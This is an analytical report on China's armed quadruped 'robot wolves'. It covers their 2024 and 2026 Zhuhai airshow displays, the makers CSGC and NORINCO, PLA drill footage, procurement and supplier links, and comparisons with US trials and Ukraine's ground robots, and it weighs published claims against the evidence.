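# China South Industries' armed "robot wolves" at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow

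## What was shown at Zhuhai, and what its makers claim

In November 2024, China South Industries Group Corporation (CSGC), a state-owned Chinese arms maker, brought a team of armed four-legged robots to Airshow China in Zhuhai, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. Four-legged robots are called quadruped robots, or robot dogs in everyday speech. A "robot wolf", from the Chinese 机器狼, is an armed or military quadruped that its maker means to operate in a group. Robot wolves are a type of unmanned ground vehicle, a military machine that moves on wheels, tracks or legs with no one aboard.

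Airshow China is a trade fair for aircraft and weapons of every kind. Kadidal (2024), in *Airshow China 2024*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that the 2024 show ran from 12 to 17 November. Bengo and Sela (2024), in *Technological Developments in China's Military Forces*, counted 1,022 companies there from 49 countries and regions. Most of the public detail about the robots comes from what CSGC's staff told Chinese state media at the show, so it is a seller's description of its own product.

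### The demonstration

The robots gave their first moving display on 9 November, three days before the airshow opened. Xinhua and CCTV (2024), in *“机器狼”“虎鲸”亮相中国航展*, described a command vehicle and three kinds of robot. The scout, or "lead wolf", goes first. It collects information on targets, takes orders within a radius of two kilometres and sends back pictures. The "shooter" carries a rifle or another weapon, depending on the mission, and attacks using the scout's data. A supply robot follows automatically with about 20 kilograms of stores and ammunition.

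Xinhua and CCTV did not name the manufacturer. The link to CSGC comes from Global Times' *China's military robo-wolves unveiled at Airshow China 2024* (2024). On 10 November, reporters from that state-run newspaper saw several robots climb down from a parked vehicle by themselves and then follow a commander's instructions. The formation on display had two strike robots, one reconnaissance robot and one transport robot. The two accounts use almost the same words to make the sales argument that the pack compensates for poor communications and weak assault capability in cities and high mountains. Both probably draw on one company text, so they are hardly independent evidence of what the system can do.

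CSGC told Global Times that the full system has a fourth type, for "operation and disposal", which was not in the formation the reporters saw. All four types share a general-purpose body and differ in what they carry. CSGC intends the robots for special forces and infantry detachments doing clearance, which means finding and removing threats ahead of other troops, in town streets, factories, mines and caves. Staff also described plans to pair the robots with drones, which a robot wolf could carry on its back.

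CSGC told Global Times that the name "robot wolves" refers to working in a group, as wolves do. Xinhua and CCTV instead say that "wolf" marks an improvement on "dog", because the new machines scout, strike and carry better than the old ones. This second explanation doesn't involve teamwork, and four robots on a display ground are weak evidence that the machines can work as a group.

### The claimed figures

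A CSGC staff member told Global Times that the robot wolf weighs 70 kilograms. The newspaper also printed three figures without attributing them to anyone, though the context suggests they came from CSGC: a combat radius of up to two kilometres, an endurance of up to three hours, and a maximum of 30 nodes in a self-organising network. Xinhua and CCTV reported the 20-kilogram load.

News reports differ on what the two-kilometre figure measures. Global Times presented it as the formation's combat radius, while Xinhua and CCTV presented it as the distance within which the scout can receive commands. If Xinhua and CCTV are right, the figure is the range of a radio link, and the robots might have enough battery to travel well beyond it.

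A rough calculation made for this report, not by CSGC, suggests that the robots could travel two kilometres out and back within their three-hour battery life. At a human walking pace of 5 km/h, the four-kilometre round trip takes 48 minutes, or about 27 percent of the three hours, and leaves about 2 hours 12 minutes for work at the far end. If rubble and stairs halve the pace, the trip takes 96 minutes, more than half of the total. This assumes that a robot lasts three hours while walking with its weapon or load on board. CSGC did not specify the conditions, and a robot that mostly stands still would drain its battery far more slowly.

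The 30 nodes are members of a self-organising network, a radio network whose members relay each other's data without a fixed base station. CSGC describes the system as linking people, vehicles and robots, so the command vehicle and the soldiers' own terminals could each take up a node, leaving room for fewer than 30 robots in a mixed team. This distinction was lost in some coverage. OECD's *China's AI-Powered 'Machine Wolf' Unveiled as Autonomous Combat Squad* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists a Taiwanese headline about 30 quadruped robots in combat formation, though Global Times reporters saw four.

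### The Grey Wolf

A second robot with a similar name, the Grey Wolf, was on display at the same show. Global Times' *China's newly unveiled light arms, robo-wolf brings versatility, tactical power* (2024) covers CSGC's new export rifles and describes the Grey Wolf as a "multi-function quadruped anti-terrorism robot". The robot's developer proposes it for urban warfare, border patrol and sniping, with a choice of Type 191 rifles, Type 171 sub-machine guns or sniper rifles. The developer also claims high accuracy "even against moving targets", but gives no hit rate or range. An employee said that in a hostage rescue, soldiers would watch the controller's screen to make sure the robot shoots only at terrorists. This suggests remote control, in which a person steers the robot or fires its weapon over a data link.

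It is unclear how the Grey Wolf relates to the four-robot pack. It could be the pack's strike robot under a product name, or a separate design for police and special forces. The article repeats the argument about wolves hunting together, which favours the first reading. But it describes the Grey Wolf as one robot with interchangeable modules, does not mention a command vehicle or a scout, and does not name the developer. Figures for one may therefore not apply to the other.

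### Who makes the robots

CSGC made the 2024 pack, according to its staff at the show. Later coverage disagreed about who makes the robot wolves. Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves*, on army drills in 2025, and To Vima, on that year's military parade in Beijing, both credited CSGC and repeated the 70-kilogram figure. Futurism's *Two Wolves* and Chinese press reports from 2026 credited China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), the larger of China's two state makers of land weapons.

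Part of the confusion comes from a corporate merger. *Scrapped Merger Upends China's State Auto Overhaul* (Caixin, 2025) describes CSGC as the parent company of Changan, a large car maker. On 4 June 2025 CSGC learned that the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved breaking it up. Jianshe Industry (建设工业), its listed small-arms subsidiary, published the terms the next day in *关于中国兵器装备集团有限公司重组进展情况的公告* (2025). The car business would become a separate state company, and the state would hand the equity in what remained of CSGC to NORINCO. Most of CSGC's revenue came from cars. According to a notice to bondholders from 中国兵器装备集团 (2025), CSGC's Chinese name, group revenue in 2024 was 327.2 billion yuan, and without the car business it would have been 43.8 billion, about 13 percent of that.

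The transfer had been approved, but the June filing warned investors that legal steps remained and that the outcome was uncertain. Ten months later, 建设工业's *2025年年度报告* (2026) still listed CSGC as Jianshe Industry's controlling shareholder, with 65.89 percent of the shares, and reported no change of control during 2025. It repeated the June plan without reporting its completion. CSGC could keep its stake in Jianshe even if NORINCO took over CSGC, but the report also named CSGC as Jianshe's ultimate controller, which would be hard to explain if the transfer were finished. As of April 2026, the government had assigned CSGC's arms business to NORINCO, but Jianshe had not yet reported the transfer as complete.

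In 2021, Cranny-Evans reported in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles* that NORINCO and CSGC had together unveiled a family of remotely operated vehicles, some of them armed. If a report credits one group with a machine that the other showed, the machine may come from a shared programme.

### NORINCO's offers in 2026

By spring 2026 NORINCO was offering foreign buyers three models of robot wolf: Yuxue for strike, Anying for surveillance and reconnaissance, and Jidi for logistics. The project manager Zeng Kan, of NORINCO's Automation Research Institute in Mianyang, Sichuan, made the offer in Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article. A week earlier, Gizmochina's *China unveils advanced robotic wolf packs built for urban warfare* (2026) had credited the newest generation to a China Ordnance Automation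 Research Institute, very likely the same body.

Zeng's figures can stand beside those for the 2024 pack:

| | CSGC pack, 2024 | NORINCO export models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 70 kg | no figure |
| Endurance | up to 3 hours | at least 2 hours per battery |
| Load | about 20 kg (supply robot) | 25 kg |
| Operating radius | up to 2 km | no figure |
| Network | up to 30 nodes | shares data in a team, no number |
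| Top speed | no figure | 15 km/h |
| Obstacles | stairs, no height given | steps of 30 cm |

The endurance figures of "up to three" and "at least two" hours could describe the same battery, so they do not necessarily show a decline. If a charge lasts two hours, the four-kilometre walk calculated above uses 40 percent of it. Handlers can swap the batteries quickly, but that is little help when the robot is two kilometres from its spare.

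The robots can carry automatic rifles, grenade launchers and micro missiles, which Zeng said are for targets within "hundreds of meters". Futurism quoted a media report that put precision strikes at up to 100 metres. The two figures may refer to different weapons, since a small missile has a longer effective range than a rifle fired from a walking robot. Zeng also said that the robots map their surroundings and plan their own routes, then wait for a person's permission to fire. Under this arrangement, called human confirmation, the machine may find and track a target, but a person must approve each strike.

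The next Zhuhai show opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to run until 13 December, according to 中华网's *中国航展上，人形机器兵首次亮相！* (2026). NORINCO exhibited its whole range of ground robots together for the first time there. The state broadcaster's report *“狼”扛枪、“虎”扛炮！机器人家族整体亮相珠海航展* (管, 汤 and colleagues, 2026) listed robot "spiders" and "tigers" with heavier firepower alongside the dogs and wolves.

The main new feature for the wolves was a carrier vehicle called the "wolf den" (狼窝). *聚焦航展丨机器狼升级！可以通过“狼窝”定向投送执行任务* (郑, 2026), published on state radio's website, describes an unmanned wheeled vehicle that covers the long distance to a dangerous area and releases several robots, which then go where wheels cannot, into alleys, ruins and stairwells. People in the rear direct the group. If it works, the den would ease the range problem calculated above, because the robots would not use battery power on the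 approach. The robots carry cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional map. NORINCO also proposes to fill the same vehicle with drones.

China Youth Daily reporters who saw the den up close described it in *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (2026) as a box the size of a shipping container, with several robots folded up inside in neat rows. Some were designed to scout and shoot. Others were one-way attack robots, which destroy themselves in the strike. Neither the 2024 pack nor the April export list included this second type. In front of the den, robots stood in groups of three as reconnaissance, support and clearance squads. The newspaper also reported a humanoid robot soldier, still a prototype, that can direct several wolves as a kind of deputy commander.

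NORINCO's spokesman Ben Chi talks as if these machines descend from CSGC's. Interviewed by 吴, 郭 and colleagues (2026) in *中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开*, he recalled the lead wolf, shooter and support robot of the previous show and presented the den as their upgrade. He added that the robots now form a pack, although CSGC had already promoted the 2024 machines as able to do so.

Zeng's chronology also fits. He dated the institute's research to 2020 and its first public robot wolf to an arms show in late 2022. This can be reconciled with a 2024 debut because Xinhua and CCTV called the 2024 event only the first *moving* display. The simplest explanation is that one team built the robots under CSGC and now sells them under NORINCO, but this is an inference. Neither man mentioned CSGC, no model name connects the 2024 robots with those of 2026, and the China Daily article omits which group owned the Mianyang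 institute before the merger. If CSGC owned it, the question is close to settled. Ben may have been claiming a rival's demonstration, or speaking loosely about Chinese robot wolves in general, if the institute already belonged to NORINCO.

### What a sales stand can prove

The two shows establish that the hardware exists. Reporters watched robots leave a vehicle and respond to instructions, and two years later they looked inside a container full of them. The stands are also good evidence of the company's intent. It lists a one-way attack robot among the variants, which shows that it wants customers to think of the robot as ammunition, and its steady focus on streets and stairwells shows that it expects them to plan for urban combat.

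Neither account of the 2024 demonstration, which took place on the organisers' own display ground, mentions shots being fired or a radio link being jammed. Bengo and Sela, who study China's military from Israel, called the reliability of reports from the show "unclear", though they added that China does not usually exaggerate what it exhibits. That record is a fair reason to believe the 70-kilogram figure. It gives much less support to their own statement that the "wolf" can patrol, attack and destroy independently, an ability that nothing reporters described at Zhuhai tested. Such a machine would come close to a lethal autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks people without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition.

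The airshow display also doesn't show how many robots are in service. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has since used robot wolves in drills and shown them in a parade, but neither company has published a production figure. The closest disclosure is an entry on "light and small unmanned intelligent equipment" among the research projects in Jianshe Industry's annual report for 2025. The company aimed to finish developing the equipment, give it to customers to try and sell a small batch. The only progress it reported was that it had completed the year's research tasks. Its managers had discussed robot dogs with visiting investors that February, but the report does not specify whether the project includes robot dogs, how many units would make a small batch, or whether the company has sold one.

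## What Chinese exercise and parade footage shows

Almost everything the public knows about how the PLA uses these robots comes from video released by the state broadcaster CCTV or the army's own media. Editors chose the shots, and a narrator usually supplies the claims about performance, so it helps to separate the footage from the commentary. A clip's origin also matters. *Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?* (Steinwehr, 2026), a fact check for the German broadcaster DW, found that a 48-second video of humanoid robots practising with machine guns in front of snowy mountains was AI-generated.

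### Cambodia, May 2024

Six months before the Zhuhai demonstration, the PLA took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, a yearly exercise with Cambodia's armed forces. Majumdar's Janes report, *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*, lists their weights as about 15 and 50 kilograms. Both were lighter than the 70-kilogram CSGC wolf.

The smaller robot scouted the streets of a mock town and sent back data on obstacles while a soldier steered it by remote control. CCTV said it could also plan its own routes and approach targets by itself, and that the larger robot could scout or attack. A press photograph shows Cambodia's commander-in-chief watching a robot dog with a machine gun, presumably the larger model.

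Later accounts often do not distinguish such machines from the wolves. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, uses "robotic wolves" for military quadrupeds in general, including rifle-carrying versions of the Go2, a commercial robot dog. A list of "wolf" sightings that uses the term this broadly can mix several designs with very different weights and loads.

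### The hills, July 2025

CCTV showed robot wolves in a drill by the 76th Group Army. Morris and Gao, in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, date the broadcast to 13 July 2025. A group army is a large ground formation of several brigades, and the 76th has about 50,000 soldiers. Two of its motorised infantry companies fought a mock battle on grassy hills. Defense Mirror described robots that walked and climbed at the pace of the infantry, some carrying weapons and others surveillance equipment. Camouflaged operators flew small drones on scouting runs and mock suicide attacks. Futurism described hillside footage, probably from the same drill, in which soldiers fired nonlethal rounds and ducked while the robots walked on. The robots had no reason to duck, since nonlethal rounds pose little danger to them.

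CCTV called this the wolves' first military drill, according to The Week's *Chinese robot wolves armed with assault rifles the new threat?* There may have been an earlier one. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026), a study of the Chinese formations facing India, lists a mock battle near the snowy southern Xinjiang border that the army's media publicised on 30 March 2025. A "Robot Wolf" armed with a QBZ-95 rifle took part, alongside a Go2. The July robots carried the newer QBZ-191, and Younten does not name the earlier robot's maker, so it could have been a different model. In that case, CCTV's claim might still be true of the CSGC design.

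In the July broadcast, a soldier named Hu Te said that he had never commanded a robot wolf before, and that companies like his wanted to make good use of "newly commissioned unmanned equipment". The word "commissioned" suggests that the army had issued the robots to his brigade and that they were not on loan from a factory. His inexperience suggests that the army had issued them recently.

CCTV went further on 6 August, saying that the wolves could approach an enemy stealthily, fire precise shots and replace soldiers in dangerous conditions, according to Arab News' *Dogs of war* (2025). The descriptions of the July footage include no target, distance or number of hits, so they provide no evidence about precision.

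### The parade, September 2025

Robot wolves appeared in Beijing on 3 September 2025, at the parade for the 80th anniversary of victory over Japan. According to To Vima, CCTV's commentary again presented them as replacements for soldiers in life-threatening situations. The parade didn't test the robots, so it adds little evidence about their performance, but it does show that the leadership was willing to display them to the world beside its nuclear missiles. Singleton and colleagues also looked for sensors in the parade footage and, judging only by visible features, found what appeared to be lidar units on some of the new equipment.

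### The beach, October 2025

The next widely reported footage shows a landing exercise. FDD's *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic “Wolves”* (2025) dates it to late October and tentatively identifies the unit as the "Huangcaoling Hero Company" of the 72nd Group Army. The group army belongs to the Eastern Theatre Command, which would probably run any operation against Taiwan.

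In the footage FDD describes, remote-controlled robots cross sand and obstacles on a beach and fire in support of the landing troops. One carries ammunition to a soldier with a shoulder-fired rocket launcher. In another clip, a robot leads a column of soldiers along an open road, then gives covering fire. FDD notes that no robot helps evacuate the wounded, a job that ground robots increasingly do in Ukraine.

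Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* (2025) describes different scenes. Robots carrying explosives run across trenches and barriers to blast lanes through them, and a robot with a gun accompanies paratroopers through jungle. The two accounts may rely on different edits of the footage. Army Recognition also noticed similarities to earlier material, including *Forging Ahead*, a documentary series that Morris and Gao date to 1 August. Some of the shots could therefore be months older than the exercise, and they may not all show one unit on one day.

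The commentary claimed more than the footage showed. The Independent, citing the Singapore-based site ThinkChina, quoted a claim that "wolfpacks" now handle "the most dangerous 200 metres", which soldiers once risked their lives to cross. The brigade commander, Wang Rui, said that the robots "absorb the first wave of enemy fire", according to The Jerusalem Post. He was describing a plan, because nobody on the beach was shooting to destroy the robots. The Jerusalem Post also called the robots autonomous, while FDD reported remote control and wrote only that the robot on the road appeared to act autonomously. The video can't settle this, because an operator may have been out of frame.

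This footage also helped spread the claim that the robots hit targets at up to 100 metres. The figure appears in The Jerusalem Post and in The Independent's *China unleashes ‘robot wolves’ during simulated beach invasion exercise*, alongside the 70-kilogram weight. Neither article describes a test supporting it. Singleton and colleagues cite a Chinese account that gives the robots a sensor range of about 150 metres for detecting and tracking targets. The 100-metre figure is best read as an advertised range for an unspecified weapon on an unspecified robot.

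The memo also repeats a range of roughly 10 kilometres and an endurance of nearly two hours. These figures are consistent with each other, since 10 kilometres in two hours is an ordinary walking pace. They may also be consistent with the two-kilometre radius given at Zhuhai, if that is the limit of the radio link rather than the battery.

### The streets, March 2026

In late March 2026, CCTV broadcast footage of robot wolves in a simulated street battle. TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026) described robots that approach and encircle enemies, cross difficult ground and fire at targets. TVB called this CCTV's first footage of the wolves in urban combat. But Singleton and colleagues cite a video from January 2026 in which robots with rifles patrol a mock town alongside infantry. TVB's claim may apply only to the newest generation.

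The claim that more than 100 robots took part also comes from TVB, a Hong Kong broadcaster. Its report describes "over 100 of these robot wolves" bearing "a weight of 25 kilograms", which cannot be right as written. The Chinese text in 扬子晚报 (2026), a Nanjing newspaper, clarifies that 25 kilograms is the load of a single robot, but it mentions only "a formation" and doesn't give the number of robots. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026), the state broadcaster's English summary, doesn't give a number either.

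The figure of 100 may have come from a different system. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations* covers a CCTV documentary, *Unmanned Competition*, that shows the wolves working with a swarm of up to 96 flying drones. If TVB drew on the same material, someone may have counted the drones as wolves. This is a guess, but "more than 100 robot wolves" should not count as evidence until someone finds a Chinese broadcast that gives the number.

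The Nanjing newspaper names the robots' developer, which is the institute behind NORINCO's export range, but it doesn't name an army unit. The robots also share their three model names with that range. The street battle may therefore have been a company demonstration, so it is weaker evidence about the army than the July and October drills.

An army drill followed within weeks. CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) reported on 19 April that drones and ground robots had led the assault in a mock city at a PLA training base. CGTN called the walking robots "robotic dogs" and did not name the unit.

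Younten's description of a clip from Tibet that same weekend goes beyond what the footage shows. He describes a robot with an acoustic weapon that could disorient hidden enemies and drive them into the open. The more playful Chinese headline he cites puts a question mark after "directional sonic weapon" and says that the robot has a big loudspeaker on its back and is playing the bugle call for a charge to its own side's soldiers.

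### Inner Mongolia, June 2026

The fullest written account of robot wolves in a drill is of Steppe Partner 2026, a joint exercise that the Chinese and Mongolian armies held from 30 May to 6 June in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Some headlines wrongly placed it in Mongolia. Chinese reports call the machines robot wolves. Robot dogs had already appeared in video from the same region the previous September, when Global Times (2025) covered an exercise with Russia and Mongolia.

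On 2 June the Chinese side staged a demonstration for its guests, which China Youth Daily covered closely. Simulated explosions disabled an infantry fighting vehicle, and its squad dismounted. The commander flew a drone over the enemy position to find obstacles, weapons and troops. Two attack drones destroyed a machine-gun post, and others dropped grenades into a trench. The assault group then ran for the obstacle belt while robot wolves fired to suppress the defenders. The robot wolves also drew fire so that the drones could find and hit whoever shot at them. Soldiers cleared the trench on foot.

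This gives the robots a more specific job than the 2025 broadcasts did. They serve partly as bait to draw out targets for the drones, which a slow and conspicuous machine could do quite well. But this was a demonstration, and the Chinese commander told China Youth Daily that his men had shown the steps in sequence. The defence ministry's spokesman said that the training used opposing troops and laser engagement, in which weapons fire light beams instead of bullets (杜, 孙 and colleagues, 2026, *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力*). Laser equipment normally registers hits, so the army may well know how often the robots hit and were hit, but it hasn't published the results.

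The exercise moved to live ammunition on 6 June. *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026), published in the army's newspaper, reports that drones and robot wolves gave covering fire while a mixed Chinese and Mongolian sniper team moved into position. The battle lasted an hour. Mongolian soldiers also tried operating the robots during the exercise, according to a Xinhua report, *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练举行结束仪式* (杜 and 王, 2026). So the controls are simple enough for visitors to use, at least under supervision.

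These reports don't identify the maker. TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* links the exercise to a wheeled-legged robot from the commercial firm Unitree. The article first places that model at the exercise, but later mentions only "similar robotic platforms". The model weighs 25 kilograms, about a third as much as the CSGC wolf. Without a better identification, the Unitree model's advertised speed and range should not be attributed to the robots in Inner Mongolia.

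### Has the army fielded them?

Younten makes the boldest case, arguing that the use of quadruped robots in the Western Theatre Command, which faces India, is "not episodic but theatre-wide, not experimental but doctrinal". His table does show wide use, with nine entries between September 2024 and April 2026 that cover all four of the command's major ground formations. In December 2025, for example, robot dogs scouted, cleared mines, attacked and carried medical supplies at over 4,300 metres in Tibet.

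But the nine entries don't show that the robots are "theatre-wide" in the sense of standard equipment. One is a demonstration for Nepali soldiers, another is a field evaluation, and a third is a media report of plans to give robot wolves to several brigades of the 76th Group Army. Most of the others show robot dogs, not wolves. A single drill shows only that one brigade had robots that day. Younten concedes that all his primary sources are Chinese state media or official army accounts. He also cites a RAND study by Shanshan Mei, which found that many line units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems.

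Singleton and colleagues say the robots "are not propaganda props", but mostly describe the PLA as "testing" them. The Taipei Times (2026), apparently summarising the same memo, called the systems "still in development". Morris and Gao saw the July 2025 drill as a "tangible step" towards using robots alongside infantry, which seems broadly accurate.

Others read the footage as a display. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told reporters that unveiling the robots builds national pride and serves to "intimidate potential adversaries" (Ahmed, *China Unveils New Military “Wolf” Robots*). Army Recognition treated the beach landing as both a showcase and a warning. It noted that legged robots are slow, noisy, easy to spot with heat sensors and fragile under fire, and that the landing would work only if drones had already suppressed the defenders.

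The two readings are compatible, since an army can show off equipment it is seriously testing. The drills are evidence of a real trial programme. Ordinary infantry in at least two group armies, on opposite sides of the country, have trained with the robots, and the tasks have grown from scouting streets in 2024 to carrying ammunition, breaching obstacles and drawing fire. The drills are much weaker evidence of fielding in quantity. The accounts give no hit rate, no count of robots that broke down or lost contact, and no number issued to any unit. Singleton and colleagues found performance under heavy jamming "unclear in open reporting".

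On 9 August 2026, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) still presented robot dogs as "new unmanned combat systems". The caption, on the army's own news site, did not include the unit's name or the number of robots.

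## What tests, purchases and combat use say about armed ground robots

The army has not published hit rates from its drills, but Chinese engineers have published a firing test. Lu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical characteristics and firing disturbances of quadruped combat platforms*, simulated how a quadruped's joints respond to gunfire, then fired live rounds from a real one on a 100-metre indoor range. *China's robotic dog can shoot like a pro*, a South China Morning Post article that The Star (2024) reprinted that March, reports that the robot fired ten-round bursts from a 7.62-millimetre machine gun at a human-sized target, and that half of the shots landed within about 5 centimetres of the centre. The newspaper compared this with the M16 rifle, which has a factory standard of 12 centimetres at that distance, a figure a skilled shooter can halve. According to the article, the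 work was led by Xu Cheng, a professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which is under US sanctions for its military ties.

The newspaper concluded that most bullets aimed at a person's chest would hit the heart region, but the 5-centimetre figure covers only half of them. If the shots follow a normal distribution, nine in ten fall within about 9 centimetres, which is still a tight group.

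Accuracy also depends heavily on the machine. The study compared two versions of the robot, and the more accurate one had a 47 percent smaller spread. If the 5-centimetre figure is for that version, the circle containing half of the other's shots had a radius of more than 9 centimetres. Neither account links the test robot to CSGC's wolf, which could be more or less accurate than both versions.

The accounts don't give the total number of bursts either. Chen, in *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate*, did report the total for a later Chinese test, in which a hovering drone fired 20 single shots at a human-sized target and hit it with all of them, half within 11 centimetres. With only 20 shots, the true hit rate could still be as low as about 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

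An indoor range, with a level floor and no wind, removes much of what makes shooting hard for a walking robot. A one-degree tilt of the gun moves the point of impact at 100 metres by about 1.75 metres, enough to miss a person, so loose rubble could ruin a shot unless the aiming system corrects for the tilt. Neither account describes the robot firing on the move, at a moving target, or at a target it first had to find. The test makes the advertised 100-metre range plausible for a stationary robot with its gun already on the target.

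### Tenders and suppliers

In November 2024, the month of the first Zhuhai demonstration, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would use AI to look for threats as a group and to clear explosives. Reuters found the tender in a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, published in October 2025, but could not determine whether any company had filled the order. The tender is better evidence of intent than a parade because it was meant for suppliers, not the public. But it covers scouting and explosive clearance, not shooting, and it doesn't show that the army received any robots. In September 2026, Baptista, also of Reuters, could not determine whether PLA tenders for humanoid robots had been filled either.

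The best-documented sales are to universities. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight university customers of Unitree, the maker of the Go2 robot dog, hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in 2022 documents that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". In a 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee, named the same university, Beihang University and Chinese police among Unitree's customers. Kharon says it remains unclear how the army got the Unitree robots in its videos.

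Other links are based on a machine's appearance. A logo is fairly strong evidence, and Kharon describes an April 2025 PLA video that shows the Go2's logo in close-up. Lidar is harder to identify. Singleton and colleagues wrote that the sensor on one wheeled military vehicle closely resembles a model from the Chinese firm Hesai, but that they could not confirm the manufacturer. They were less careful with another picture, of a soldier training with a robot. Its caption names Hesai's rival RoboSense as the lidar's maker without qualification. The memo credits that picture to a user of a Pakistani defence forum in 2022 and cites no purchase record for the sensor. It also puts the Chinese share of global lidar sales at nearly 80 percent, which makes a Chinese sensor on a Chinese robot unsurprising but doesn't show which company supplied it.

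In 2026, Kharon named Wuba Intelligent Technology in Hangzhou as a maker of the wolves. Wuba is a subsidiary of the China South Industries Group Automation Research Institute, whose name suggests it is the institute that now sells wolves for NORINCO. If so, the same organisation probably made both generations.

Kharon's evidence linking Wuba to Unitree is much weaker. Baweitong, a transport-data company, signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree in March. Kharon does not show that the wolves contain Unitree components.

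The FDD memo also argues for US sanctions, export controls and possibly tariffs, objecting that Unitree and several other Chinese robotics firms were still free of US restrictions. That gives FDD a reason to treat commercial robot dogs and purpose-built robot wolves as one programme, though it doesn't make the memo's facts wrong.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, Stan (2026) reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. The same update added the lidar maker RoboSense, according to Сизов (2026) in *Пентагон заявляє, що Alibaba, Baidu, BYD та Unitree підтримують китайську армію*. Another lidar maker, Hesai, was already listed. The list records the US government's judgement, so it doesn't independently confirm that either lidar maker supplied the wolves.

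### The makers' pledge

Unitree had pledged not to weaponise its general-purpose robots. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) lists it as a signatory of an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. In the letter, which Boston Dynamics published as *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies also promise not to "support others to do so" and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They do not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. CSGC and NORINCO are not among the six signatories, so the pledge does not cover wolves that they build themselves.

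Unitree has given much the same answer each time its robots have turned up armed. In 2022, after Russian media showed a Go1 with a rocket launcher, the company said its products were for civilian use and it could not trace the robot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. In an interview carried by *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*, its marketing manager, Duke Huang, later said the company learnt of another such video from the internet and "can't control how buyers use the dog". ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers* reported that in August 2025 Unitree blamed third parties for all military modifications.

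The pledge could have little practical effect even if all of this is true. A harder test is whether Unitree helps military buyers after the sale. Singleton and colleagues cite public tenders in which Chinese military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, sought robot-dog support services through firms including Unitree. If the company supported an armed robot under such a contract, it broke its promise, but their memo doesn't establish that it did. Unitree did not answer questions from Reuters or Kharon, but its silence is hard to interpret. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that Chinese secrecy rules from March 2025 would forbid the company to disclose what it knew.

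### American trials

The United States has also armed a Unitree robot. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 in September 2023 to fire it remotely. Kharon dates the test to November. Neither source gives the number of shots, the hit rate or the Marines' verdict, so the trial is evidence of little more than interest.

Ghost Robotics, a US maker, has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 quadrupeds, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search. At more than $165,000 each, they are expensive to use as decoys. Boston Dynamics earlier built a giant quadruped for the US military, but it never got beyond the experimental stage, partly because it was too noisy, according to the South China Morning Post.

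### Ukraine

Ukraine has far more experience of ground robots in combat, mostly with wheeled or tracked machines. Its robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*) and just over 25,000 in August (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). These totals include supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, so they are not counts of armed missions. Ukraine also ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year (UNITED24 Media, *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*), so it evidently finds them useful and probably expects to lose many of them.

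Figures for losses are poor. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares the claim in its title with the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 3,213 since 2022. The General Staff's count is smaller despite covering a longer period, possibly because a hit does not always destroy a robot. Neither figure gives a loss rate without the number of Russian robots in use, and neither covers Ukraine's own losses or broken radio links.

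The closest combat test of the wolves' advertised assault role took place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. In early November 2026, Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* described an attack by 28 armed robots, some with automatic grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others built to blow themselves up. The account comes from the Russian side, which had an interest in reporting a failure. Axe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones won, but that Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. That may be right, but it relies on sending more robots and offers no way to counter the drones.

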